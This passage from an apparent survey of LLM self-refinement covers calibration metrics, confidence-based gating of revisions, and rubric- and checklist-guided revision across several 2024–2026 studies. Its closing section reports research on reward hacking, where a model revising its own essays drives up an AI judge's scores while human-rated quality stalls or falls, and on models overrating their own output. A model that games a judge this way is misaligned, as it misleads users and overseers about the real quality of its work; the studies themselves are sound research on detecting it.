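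$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

The example's ECE is 0.15, and lower is better. But a low ECE doesn't make the ratings useful. This model got six of the ten answers right, so if it had rated every answer 60%, its ECE would have been zero, and a reader couldn't have told which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example's AUROC is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for ratings that are no better than chance.

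### Asking for better calibration

*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can improve its calibration by criticizing itself. The prompt named the criterion, telling the model to look for ambiguities and overlooked steps that could improve both its accuracy and the calibration of its confidence score, then give a new answer and score. Four models did this for five rounds on six sets of questions. On average, calibration got worse on factual questions and slightly better on math.

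They also report the ECE of two models with 7 billion parameters, before and after self-critique and after a training method described below:

| Model and questions | No critique | Self-critique | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, single facts | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| Qwen 2.5, facts that need several steps | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
| Qwen 2.5, math | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
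| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, single facts | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, facts that need several steps | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, math | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 |

Self-critique raised the error in all six rows, though some of the increases were tiny. The researchers also asked how *uncertain* the model was about the question instead of how sure it was about its answer. With that wording, self-critique lowered the error in three of six cases, but never by more than 0.005. Across the models, asking about uncertainty gave better calibration on open-ended questions, while asking about confidence gave better calibration on multiple-choice questions.

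Over repeated rounds, Llama's average confidence fell and Qwen's rose, whatever the type of question. Better calibration generally requires higher confidence ratings for right answers and lower ones for wrong answers, and rereading apparently didn't help the models distinguish the two.

The prompt also let the model change its answers, which complicates the result. Qwen's accuracy on the multi-step factual questions fell by 2.2 points during self-critique. If an overconfident model loses that much accuracy and keeps the same ratings, its ECE rises by about 0.02, which is more than the increase in the table.

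A prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model leave its claims unchanged and revise only the confidence scores and the reasons for them. The prompt labels each claim and asks for a score above 0.8 if the claim is correct, about 0.5 if it is uncertain, and nearly 0 if it is incorrect. The model therefore doesn't have to judge its own claims, as it would in self-refinement, where no labels are supplied.

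The training method in the table also uses correct answers, but only during training. GPT-4o compared a small model's reasoning with a reference solution and critiqued the small model's stated confidence. The small model then learned to write such critiques. Training on about 2,000 questions clearly improved calibration on the multi-step factual questions and, to a lesser degree, on math. It made little difference on single facts, perhaps because those answers contain less reasoning to examine.

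### Admitting limits

For some requests, a model should express uncertainty by saying that it can't do what the user asks. Ho and Fan (2025), in *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement*, tested ten models on 930 such requests, including requests for live information, questions with false premises, and tasks that require seeing or hearing something.

They added a critique and a revision to an existing procedure in which the model answers, lists points of confusion or things it would need to look up, and then writes a better answer. The critique scored the answer on how clearly it acknowledged its limitations, how useful its guidance was, and whether it was right to offer or withhold a direct solution. The revision prompt instructed the model to change only the parts faulted in the critique.

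GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 for honesty and helpfulness combined. The existing procedure raised the models' average scores by 2.3% to 23.4%, and the critique and revision raised them by a further 1.4% to 4.3%. Llama 3 8B's average, for example, rose from 5.9 to 6.9 and then to 7.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model list what it didn't know before it rewrote the answer.

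The last step may not have made the answers more honest. Ho and Fan also counted honest answers, but only among the plain answers and those from the existing procedure, so better guidance alone could explain the final gain. The test also can't detect excessive caution, since it was built from requests that call for an admission or a correction. A model that added "I may be wrong" to every answer might do well on it and still be badly calibrated on easy questions.

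### Telling a model to stand by its answer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, used confidence as a reason to leave an answer alone. Their "If-or-Else" prompt told the model to maintain its answer if it was "very confident" and to update it otherwise. They were responding to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, whose critique prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implied that it had some.

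GPT-4 solved 92.5% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K with its first answers. Its accuracy fell to 88.4% after the critical prompt and rose to 93.4% after the If-or-Else prompt. Across five tasks, the If-or-Else prompt improved on the first answers of four models by an average of 0.2 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Its advantage over the critical prompt was larger, mainly because the critical prompt lowered scores so much.

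In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) reran the published prompts on two newer small models and found no gain. Qwen3.5 4B fell from 81.8% to 81.5%, and the 9B version fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. A follow-up prompt that asked the model to choose between its two answers brought the larger model back to 88.2%, and the researchers attribute the remaining loss to answers that the scoring program couldn't read. OpenAI has retired the GPT-3.5 version that showed the largest original gain, so nobody can check that result directly.

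*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on what such prompts do. In its experiment, Llama 3 8B answered questions and then received one of three prompts. The neutral prompt only repeated the question. The confidence prompt said the answer was probably correct and asked the model to refine it. The critique prompt asked, "Are you sure?" and told the model to reconsider. None of the prompts contained information about whether the particular answer was right.

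| Task | Damage: neutral | Damage: confidence | Damage: critique | Repair: neutral | Repair: confidence | Repair: critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 8.3% | 6.5% | 22.3% | 44.9% | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 5.1% | 1.0% | 28.9% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 36.0% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 14.0% | 3.9% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 8.9% | 62.3% |

(The original table gives 26.0% for the critique prompt's repair rate on MMLU, but the change and average printed beside it both imply 36.0%.)

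On every task, the confidence prompt kept more right answers and corrected fewer wrong ones, while the critique prompt did the reverse. Both prompts mainly changed how likely the model was to change its answer.

### From repairs and damage to accuracy

To find out which prompt is best, it is necessary to combine the two rates. Suppose a model answers $N$ questions with accuracy $a$. It starts with $aN$ right answers, and revision damages a share $d$ of them, which leaves $a(1-d)N$. It also starts with $(1-a)N$ wrong answers, and revision repairs a share $r$ of those, which adds $(1-a)rN$. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the new accuracy:

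$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)r$$

With an old accuracy of 0.70, a repair rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.10, the new accuracy is 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72. If the damage rate is 0.15, the new accuracy is 0.595 + 0.09 = 0.685, which is lower than before revision. The break-even damage rate is about 0.13. It is much lower than the repair rate because there are more right answers to damage than wrong ones to repair.

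The break-even damage rate falls as a model's initial accuracy rises. At an initial accuracy of 0.90 and the same repair rate, any damage rate above 0.033 lowers accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 Turbo damaged only 3.2% of its right answers on GSM8K and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B damaged 8.3% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose by seven points because it started at 71.0% and repaired 44.9% of its wrong answers.

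Applying the identity to the three prompts gives these accuracies for Llama:

| Task | First answers | Neutral | Confidence | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% | 78.1% | 75.9% | 69.1% |
| MMLU | 62.2% | 64.0% | 62.3% | 57.8% |
| BoolQ | 62.3% | 64.8% | 63.2% | 57.5% |

Repeating the question worked best on all three tasks. The confidence prompt did no harm, but it did not provide most of that benefit on MMLU and BoolQ. The critique prompt was worse than not revising.

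The reason the critique prompt failed is especially clear on BoolQ. Its questions have only two possible answers, so switching a wrong answer always corrects it. After "Are you sure?", Llama switched 62.3% of its wrong answers and 45.4% of its right ones. It therefore switched wrong answers at 1.37 times the rate of right ones, which is better than chance. But because 62.3% of its answers were right to begin with, it needed a ratio of at least 1.65 to avoid lowering its accuracy.

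*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models on BoolQ. Each model revised the same first answers under five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. The one labeled neutral did the least harm, and stronger encouragement to switch increased the number of correct answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected. The neutral instruction was to keep the answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Much like the cautious rule in the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, it pointed the model to evidence it could check, which "your answer is likely to be correct" does not do.

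Training can improve both rates together. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples that paired a question and an earlier answer with the correct answer. When all the earlier answers were right, the model learned to keep nearly all its answers. When they were all wrong, it learned to reverse its answers, and on BoolQ it changed 98.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. When the examples mixed right and wrong earlier answers, revision raised BoolQ accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. After ordinary training, revision raised it only from 63.6% to 63.8%.

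### Revising only when confidence is low

The third use of confidence, called a gate, keeps the decision whether to revise out of the revision prompt. The model answers, and a program obtains a confidence score, either by asking for a rating or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to its words. If the score is below a threshold, the program requests a revision. Otherwise it returns the answer.

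Let $s_w$ be the share of wrong answers that the gate sends for revision, and $s_r$ the share of right answers. Chen and colleagues give the gain over never revising as

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,s_w\,r - a\,s_r\,d$$

where $r$ and $d$ are the repair and damage rates among the answers that the gate sends. The gate therefore pays if

$$\frac{s_w}{s_r} > \frac{a\,d}{(1-a)\,r}$$

In the example with an accuracy of 0.70, a repair rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.15, the right-hand side is about 1.17. Suppose the gate sends 80% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones to revision, and the repair and damage rates stay the same. The ratio is 2, and accuracy rises to 73.0%, compared with 70% for never revising and 68.5% for always revising.

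If always revising already helps, the gate must also do better than always revising, so the damage it prevents must exceed the repairs it blocks. With a damage rate of 0.10, always revising gives 72% accuracy. The same gate blocks 1.8 points of repairs but prevents 4.2 points of damage, which raises accuracy to 74.4%.

A gate needs wrong answers to tend to get lower ratings than right ones, which is what AUROC measures. It doesn't need calibrated scores, because if a model adds 20 points to every rating, the program can raise the threshold by 20 and make the same decisions. Even a good ranking may not be enough, because a model can be unsure of an answer and also unable to improve it.

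Li and colleagues ran a small test of GPT-3.5 on 100 math problems. They called the model confident about a problem if it gave the same answer over repeated runs, which it did for 87 problems. The critical prompt lowered accuracy on those 87 from 82.8% to 77.4%, but raised it on the other 13 from 27.7% to 39.2%. Revising only those 13 gave an overall accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 75.6% for never revising and 72.4% for always revising. The gain over never revising is one or two problems, and it required the repeated runs, which a program could have used to pick the most common answer instead.

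*Reflective Confidence* (2025) describes a gate that acts before the answer is complete. The program tracks the model's confidence during reasoning and pauses generation when confidence falls below a threshold. It then asks the model to review its work so far, adds the correction to the partial reasoning, and lets the model continue.

### How well gates work

Zhang compared never revising, always revising and using a gate in 29 open models on three tasks. The gate was a separate classifier, trained on labeled examples to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. It used confidence scores along with features such as the answer's length and format. These four results show how much the outcome varied:

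| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, causal inference | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the first row, the gate kept many of the repairs and blocked much of the damage. In the second row, nearly all the gain came from revision, so comparing the gated results only with the first answers would make the gate look far more useful than it was. In the last row, the gate blocked a gain of 27.6 points.

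The gate beat both alternatives in 29 of the 78 model and task combinations for which Zhang reports a result. Nineteen of these were on BoolQ, where the median gain over never revising was only half a point. The true benefit may be smaller, because Zhang couldn't confirm that every test used questions the gate hadn't seen in training.

A gate can also save computation because it is applied before the model writes a revision. On BoolQ, where Zhang's procedure usually chose the gate as the best policy, the chosen policies avoided a median of 56.5% of the text needed to revise every answer. On causal inference, the median saving was only 2%.

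The best policy also depends on how serious the errors are. With an accuracy of 0.70, a repair rate of 0.30 and a damage rate of 0.10, revising 100 answers repairs nine and damages seven. A developer who considers a damaged answer twice as bad as an unrepaired one would count this as a net loss of five, and should prefer a stricter gate or no revision. Zhang includes such a weight in the formula for a gate's value but tested only the case where repairs and damage count equally.

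Chen and colleagues looked for cases where a gate could gain at least one percentage point. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 12B, and considered only answers that the scoring program could read both before and after revision. Only one of the 25 model-task combinations they analyzed for gating had both a usable confidence signal and room for a gain that large.

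The obstacle depended on the model's size. The two smallest models often changed their answers, usually for the worse, and their confidence didn't identify the errors well enough. For the 0.8B model on science questions, for example, the best available signal had an AUROC of 0.65, while a one-point gain would have required 0.84. The models with 4 billion parameters or more often had better signals, but on most tasks they changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers. Even a perfect gate could have gained at most about 3.6 points over the better of always revising and never revising.

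The exception was Qwen3.5 9B on trivia questions. Its best signal had an AUROC of 0.77, above the required 0.71, and a perfect gate could have gained 2.6 points. But the researchers had picked that signal after comparing several on the same data. When they fixed the signal in advance, the gate gained only 0.5 points on new questions. The case for gating was therefore marginal at best for models of up to 12 billion parameters.

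This result may depend on the revision prompt, which instructed the model to fix errors if needed and otherwise keep its answer. That is close to telling the model not to change its answer, which may explain why the larger models changed so little. A gate would have more chance to help with a prompt that led to more repairs. The study also doesn't settle the question for current frontier models. It included two much larger models but had no confidence scores for them, so it couldn't test a gate on them.

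## General standards, task rubrics and question-specific checklists

Criteria in refinement prompts range from general standards, such as "be complete", to specific instructions, such as "mention that the museum closes at 5 on most Fridays". The second example gives the model almost the whole answer. A large effect from one kind of criterion may not carry over to another.

### From "improve this" to a list of failures

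*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) gives two rubrics for judging medical advice. One applies to any question, and the other is for a single question from a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who wants to know how much longer they can expect to live.

Suppose a model has drafted this reply: "Many people your age with mild heart trouble live another ten years or more. Stay active and eat well." A revision prompt could then offer any of these levels of guidance:

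| Level | What the prompt adds | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion | "Improve this answer." | what would make the answer better |
| General quality | "Make it more complete." | what a complete answer to a medical question includes |
| Rubric for the task | If critical information is missing, point this out and ask for it. | which information is missing here |
| Checklist for the question | Ask about the type of heart condition, how long the person has had it, and past treatment. Don't predict a number of years without enough information. Keep a neutral tone. | which of these items the draft fails |
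| List of failed items | The answer should ask about the heart condition and its treatment. It should not predict a number of years. | how to word the changes |

The rubric and checklist rows paraphrase criteria from the paper, and the rest is invented. Each level from "improve this" to the checklist defines a good answer more precisely than the one before. The list of failed items adds an assessment of this draft but doesn't refine the definition further.

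Madaan and colleagues tested early on how much detail matters, although they varied the critique rather than the criterion. The differences in code optimization, described earlier, were small. When the task was to reverse a review's sentiment, the score was 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. For writing acronyms, the scores were 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0, in the same order. The critique may have supplied the goal of the revision as well as a diagnosis, since the sentiment score was 0 without one.

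### Writing 9,898 checklist items

RefineBench is the main test of question-specific checklists. Lee and colleagues took its problems from the California bar exam, essay exams at three South Korean universities, a Stanford collection of mathematics and statistics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard questions from many fields. Some problems came with an institution's marking criteria. Most had only a reference answer, and for these the researchers had language models draft the checklist.

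Their prompt for this step gave the models two instructions that are hard to reconcile. The checklist items had to apply to any response, rather than simply ask whether something in the reference answer appears in it. But they also had to be very specific, such as whether the response mentions a particular piece of knowledge or reaches a certain intermediate conclusion, and could not be about general clarity or fluency.

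The researchers checked the items by having GPT-4.1 mark the reference answers against them, and dropped the 1.1% that the reference answers failed. Experts with PhDs then reviewed 854 items and judged 96.1% appropriate. The final checklists have between 1 and 23 items, with an average of 9.9. Checklists for law questions are the longest on average, at 13.4 items.

These checks show that the items are reasonable for marking, but they don't test how much of the solution the items reveal, which matters once the model also sees the list.

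### The effect of seeing the checklist

The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model's answer met every item. Turn 1 is the first answer, and each later turn is a revision.

| Model | Information at revision | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | full checklist, unmarked | 4.7 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
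| Llama 3.1 70B | failed items only | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | full checklist, unmarked | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | failed items only | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |

An answer passes only if it meets every item on its checklist, so fixing a few missing items can sharply raise the percentage of answers that pass. Gemini's first answers met 72.5% of all checklist items, but only 29.5% of the answers met every item on their list.

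Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine to some extent but have difficulty identifying what needs fixing. The table supports only part of this. Nearly all the gain from the unmarked checklist came in the first revision, when verdicts on the draft added little. Being told which items had failed added 5.7 points for Gemini, while Llama scored slightly higher without that information.

The verdicts became important later. Llama never reached 50% with the unmarked checklist, but reached 69.7% when it received a new list of failures each turn. Gemini ended 18.9 points higher with the verdicts than without them.

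A likely explanation is that the model can make the first revision without finding faults, by rewriting the whole answer to fit the checklist. After that, it has to notice which items the new version still misses, and both models largely stopped improving at this point. Because the models had been given the checklist, this is evidence that they are weak at finding faults. However, the prompts may account for part of the gap. The prompt with the unmarked checklist let the model stop if it saw nothing left to refine, while the prompt with failed items always asked for a revision.

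The near-zero gains without any criteria are weaker evidence that models are poor at finding faults. In one bar exam question, a seller of land tries to back out of a contract. The checklist includes possible defenses such as laches, which bars a claim after unreasonable delay. The reference answer mentions laches only to say that it doesn't apply. A model that leaves it out may have overlooked a fault, or may not know that an examiner would expect the answer to discuss it.

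### Items that contain the answer

Real items from RefineBench differ greatly in how much of the solution they provide:

| Question | Checklist item, shortened | What the item adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which three of eight groups correctly match a type of mimicry or signaling with two species and a trait? | The response lists only the correct groups, "(i.e., 1, 4, and 8)". | the answer |
| The same question | The response lists the groups in ascending order. | nothing, since the question already required this |
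| How long would an optimized interpreter for a toy programming language take to run? | The response examines only the second character of each statement. | the main trick |
| What is the probability that a randomly jumping marble escapes? | The response recognizes that the escape probability is linear or constant away from the two special bins. | the key step of the proof |
| What can the buyer claim when a seller of land breaks the contract? | The response discusses reformation of the contract to correct the wrong road name. | the relevant legal remedy |
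| Who played white in this chess game? | The response correctly identifies the player. | nothing |

A checklist can therefore supply content as well as direction. The 15 items for the land contract amount to an outline of a good answer and name most of the legal doctrines, but the five items for the chess question don't help a model that doesn't recognize the game.

Lee and colleagues don't report how common each kind of checklist item is or how often models fixed each kind. Llama's results suggest that items about content accounted for much of the improvement. Llama passed 4.7% of the problems on its own and 45.0% after being shown the checklists once. About a third of the problems are in mathematics, so reminders about format and completeness alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

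Lenient marking could also have contributed. GPT-4.1, the judge, agreed with human experts on 90% of the verdicts they checked, but its prompt, as printed, doesn't include the reference answer. To mark the chess item, for example, GPT-4.1 would have to recognize the game without being given the answer, so a revised answer that confidently names the wrong player might pass.

A further experiment could separate content from direction by removing the solutions from the items. For example, "Lists only the correct groups" would replace the item that gives their numbers. Any remaining gain would better estimate how much a criterion can help when its author doesn't already know the answer.

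### Half a checklist

Lee and colleagues also ran guided refinement with part of each checklist hidden. The program could report failures on only half the items, rounded down. With a nine-item checklist, it could report on four items, and the model had to work out the other five itself.

Models handled the reported failures well but not the hidden ones. If half a checklist had conveyed the examiner's general standards, the models should have done better on the other half too. Checklist writers therefore can't count on a model to meet a requirement that the list leaves out.

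This result fits the view that models can repair faults but not find them. However, the prompt asked the model to refine its answer by considering the listed feedback, so the model may have addressed only that feedback. Comparing results on the same hidden items under ordinary self-refinement would show whether the partial list helped with them, made no difference, or distracted the model from them.

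### Generated rubrics and expert rubrics

Most users don't have an examiner's checklist, but they can ask a model to write one. Three studies from 2026 tested how well model-written rubrics guide revision.

#### Medical answers

Chen and colleagues used 254 questions from HealthBench. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the first answers, which met about 59% of the physicians' criteria by weighted score. Llama 3.3 70B compared each answer with a rubric and wrote a plan of edits. The smaller model then carried out the plan, with instructions to change nothing else. A stronger model found the faults, so this isn't self-refinement in the strict sense. In every arm, a judge scored the results against the physicians' criteria.

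| Rubric used for the edits | Score after revision | Gain | Share of the physicians' requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-critique) | 64.4 | +5.5 | – |
| Written by GPT-4o from the question | 65.7 | +6.7 | 40.8% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 70B with retrieved medical sources | 68.2 | +9.2 | 50.2% |
| Written by physicians | 74.1 | +15.2 | 100% |

In the last row, the reviser has the scoring key, so the result is an upper limit and not a fair test of physicians against models. The generated rubrics are more realistic, and they added 1.2 and 3.7 points to what self-critique achieved without a rubric. Chen and colleagues report that each gain was significant but don't report whether the differences between rubrics were, so the 1.2 points could be due to chance.

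The generated rubrics added less to the self-critique result than their coverage would predict. The physicians' rubric added 9.7 points. If the benefit were proportional to coverage, GPT-4o's rubric would have added about 4.0 points and the retrieval-based one about 4.9. One reason for the shortfall may be that only 28% to 29% of the requirements in the generated rubrics matched anything the physicians had asked for. The model therefore probably made some edits that the judge didn't reward, even if they were sound medical advice.

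Chen and colleagues removed, one at a time, the stages that the retrieval system used to build its rubrics. Coverage fell by 14.6 points without the stage that worked out what the user needed but hadn't mentioned, and by only 0.4 points without the stage that broke the medical evidence into separate facts. For these questions, the useful criteria seem to have depended more on the user's situation than on a fuller list of facts.

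#### One rubric for a whole task

The general medical rubric from the start of this section covered only 4.2% of the physicians' requirements. With a different judge, the figure was 28.5%, so the coverage figures are rough. Chen and colleagues didn't test this rubric in revision, but *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) did test rubrics written for a whole task.

Their method starts with documents that reviewers have annotated. A model reads the comments and writes a rubric that might explain them. It then uses the rubric to predict the comments on particular passages, compares its predictions with the real comments, and improves the rubric. After ten rounds, the program keeps the version that predicted best on a separate validation set.

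For the revision test, a model wrote deliberately poor texts in six fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro revised them three times, with no rubric, with the first rubric, or with the refined one. The table gives the average number of additional items that the texts satisfied on a reference rubric written for the field:

| Field | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +3.87 | +4.88 | +4.95 |
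| Chemistry | +2.92 | +4.56 | +4.73 |
| Cybersecurity | +1.98 | +2.10 | +2.08 |
| Education | +0.84 | +0.82 | +0.78 |
| Health | +6.29 | +6.86 | +8.07 |
| Materials | +4.53 | +4.97 | +5.17 |
| Average | +3.41 | +4.03 | +4.30 |

Revision without a rubric produced about four-fifths of the final gain. This contrasts sharply with RefineBench, but these texts were poor by design, so they probably had faults that a strong model could see without being told the standard. The rubric added the most in health and chemistry, though the health results varied widely between runs, much more than the chemistry results.

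Accurate criteria don't always help a model revise. The learned rubrics for education received full marks for covering the reference rubric, yet they gave no benefit in revision. The model may already have been applying those criteria without being asked, or it may have lacked the information needed to meet the remaining ones.

The test was also easier than learning from real reviewers, because the comments in these six fields came from a model that had the reference rubrics. Yoshida and colleagues didn't use the reference rubrics to guide revision, so their study can't show how much better an expert's rubric would have been.

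#### When generated rubrics beat human ones

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, did compare human and generated rubrics, using the 1,000 requests in a benchmark called WritingBench. A model drafted a text, received a review based on a rubric, and revised up to four times. It stopped early if the rubric score reached 0.9, and otherwise the program returned the draft with the highest score. The published results for three writers include:

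| Writer | Single answer, no feedback | Human rubrics | Rubrics by Kimi-K2 | Rubrics by LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.745 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.843 |

The single-answer scores come from the study's main benchmark results, so the settings may differ slightly. Feedback also gave the models extra attempts and a choice among drafts, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the rubrics.

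Generated rubrics did at least as well as human ones for three writers, but human rubrics did better for a fourth, LongCat-Flash-Chat. A rubric generator with only 4 billion parameters, trained on 19,000 examples, raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score to 0.864, the highest reported for that writer.

This seems to contradict the medical study, where the physicians' rubrics were far better, but the difference may come from the scoring. HealthBench uses criteria written by the same physicians, while WritingBench generates criteria for each request, which generated rubrics may resemble more closely than human rubrics do. In both studies, the rubrics that did better may be the ones most similar to the scoring criteria, so neither study shows whose rubrics would produce better text for a reader.

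The more specific rubrics also take more time and computation to write. The retrieval system made six model calls and took about 43 seconds to write criteria for one medical question. This may be reasonable for a high-stakes answer, but a rubric for a whole task can be written once and reused for every later answer.

### Wording and number of criteria

None of these studies changed only the wording or only the number of criteria, so their evidence is indirect. Much of it is consistent with Dewri's impression from the GIER pilot that fewer criteria, tied to visible behavior, work better.

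Zhao and colleagues use a similar reduction. A model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities for a writing request, then merges or discards them until five to eight remain. It then describes several levels of performance for each quality, based on features a reader could see in the text. The levels for argument quality, for example, might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether the writer explains the connection.

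A 4-billion-parameter model trained without rubrics scored 0.725 on WritingBench. Training with complete rubrics generated in one call did no better, at 0.719, while training with rubrics generated in stages raised the score to 0.816. The models received the rubrics in the first prompt, not at revision, and each kind of rubric also determined which examples the model learned from.

The medical study found a similar gap in coverage. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote a rubric directly from the question, the rubric covered 6.3% of the physicians' requirements. Coverage rose to 50.2% when the same model worked in stages with retrieved sources.

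More stages don't guarantee a tidy list, however. The generated rubric for the 74-year-old's question has 15 items. Two involve asking whether the person smokes, and four others restate earlier items as faults. One requires the answer to state that cardiovascular disease is a major cause of death, which a worried patient doesn't need to hear. A model that followed every item would probably write a long and rather tactless reply.

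A larger set of criteria is sometimes better. In a test on reviews of research proposals, the method in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* expanded its rubric from five criteria to nine. The new ones covered misplaced content, unclear wording, literature reviews that only list papers, and things worth praising. The method also defined when each criterion does and doesn't apply. For example, the criterion on missing citations came to exclude general introductory statements and sentences that are merely unclear.

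The boundaries between criteria may matter more than the number of criteria. Dewri found that overlapping definitions caused problems, and nine distinct criteria could be easier to follow than five that overlap. The evidence is limited, though. The longer rubric raised the score for predicting reviewers' comments on research proposals only from 3.21 to 3.42 out of 10. In the RuHarness experiment described earlier, ten selected criteria did better than the full list, but they were selected for how well each predicted failure, so the two lists differed in more than length.

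A list written for a judge may also need editing before a model can revise from it. Lee and colleagues turned each failed question, such as "Does the response accurately...?", into an instruction that began "The response should accurately...". When they showed the full checklist, they kept the questions but told the model not to answer them one by one. The medical rubric would need more editing, because its negative items let a judge subtract points but are redundant for a model that already has the positive versions.

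## When the score rises and the quality does not

A judge has to interpret a criterion, just as the revising model does. Suppose a developer wants the museum's answer to be "complete", meaning that a visitor could use it to plan a Friday visit. The judge might take "complete" to mean that the answer repeats everything in the notice. If a revision adds that the museum closes on Mondays, the score goes up, even though that detail doesn't help the visitor plan for Friday.

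The stated criterion, the judge's reading of it and the quality that people wanted can therefore all differ. Let $q$ be the quality and $e$ the judge's error, so that the score is $s = q + e$. A revision then changes the score by

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta e$$

A constant scoring error is harmless because, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the outputs correctly. The error becomes a problem when revision increases it. Raising a score by exploiting flaws in the scoring is called reward hacking. It doesn't require intent, because a procedure that keeps favoring high scores will also favor outputs the judge overrates.

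### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether this happens when a model revises its own work. They started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored an essay and gave written feedback, and the same model acting as writer then revised the essay. They ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4.

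The writer, the judge and the human raters all received the same four-item rubric: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth (how developed and original the ideas are), details (how vivid the description is) and style (the writer's voice). The judge and the raters scored each item from 1 to 10, then gave an overall score on the same scale.

Three people rated each version, drawn from a pool of 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. No rater saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't favor a version just because it came later. The researchers also used the same model as an "offline" judge, which scored each version without seeing the conversation that produced it.

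With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Conventions was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, the human scores stopped improving after one round or declined in the later ones.

This fits a finding in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) that models rating graduate students' academic writing came closer to human scores on grammar and vocabulary than on most other criteria. People and models can agree more easily on whether a verb form is wrong than on whether an essay still sounds like its writer.

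#### What the writer and judge could see

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the writer and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, and that a shared history makes them misread the rubric in the same way. But the offline judge was also the same model with the same rubric, and its scores for GPT-3.5's essays stayed close to the human ones. Something in the conversation must therefore have contributed to the higher scores.

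A judge that can see its earlier advice may score an essay higher for following it, whether or not the essay is better. But that wouldn't explain why giving the two roles different histories helped, since the judge could still see some of its advice. With only 23 essays in each combination, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

GPT-4 showed less of the problem. Its scores exceeded the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Stronger models may therefore be less susceptible, but comparing two old models isn't enough to establish this.

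### Self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own output. They define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score $\hat{s}_i$ for an output and its true quality $q_i$:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{s}_i - q_i)$$

A positive value means the model overrates its own output. A bias of zero can result from many small overestimates balanced by a few large underestimates, so they also calculated distance skewness, which is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if every error has the same size and direction.

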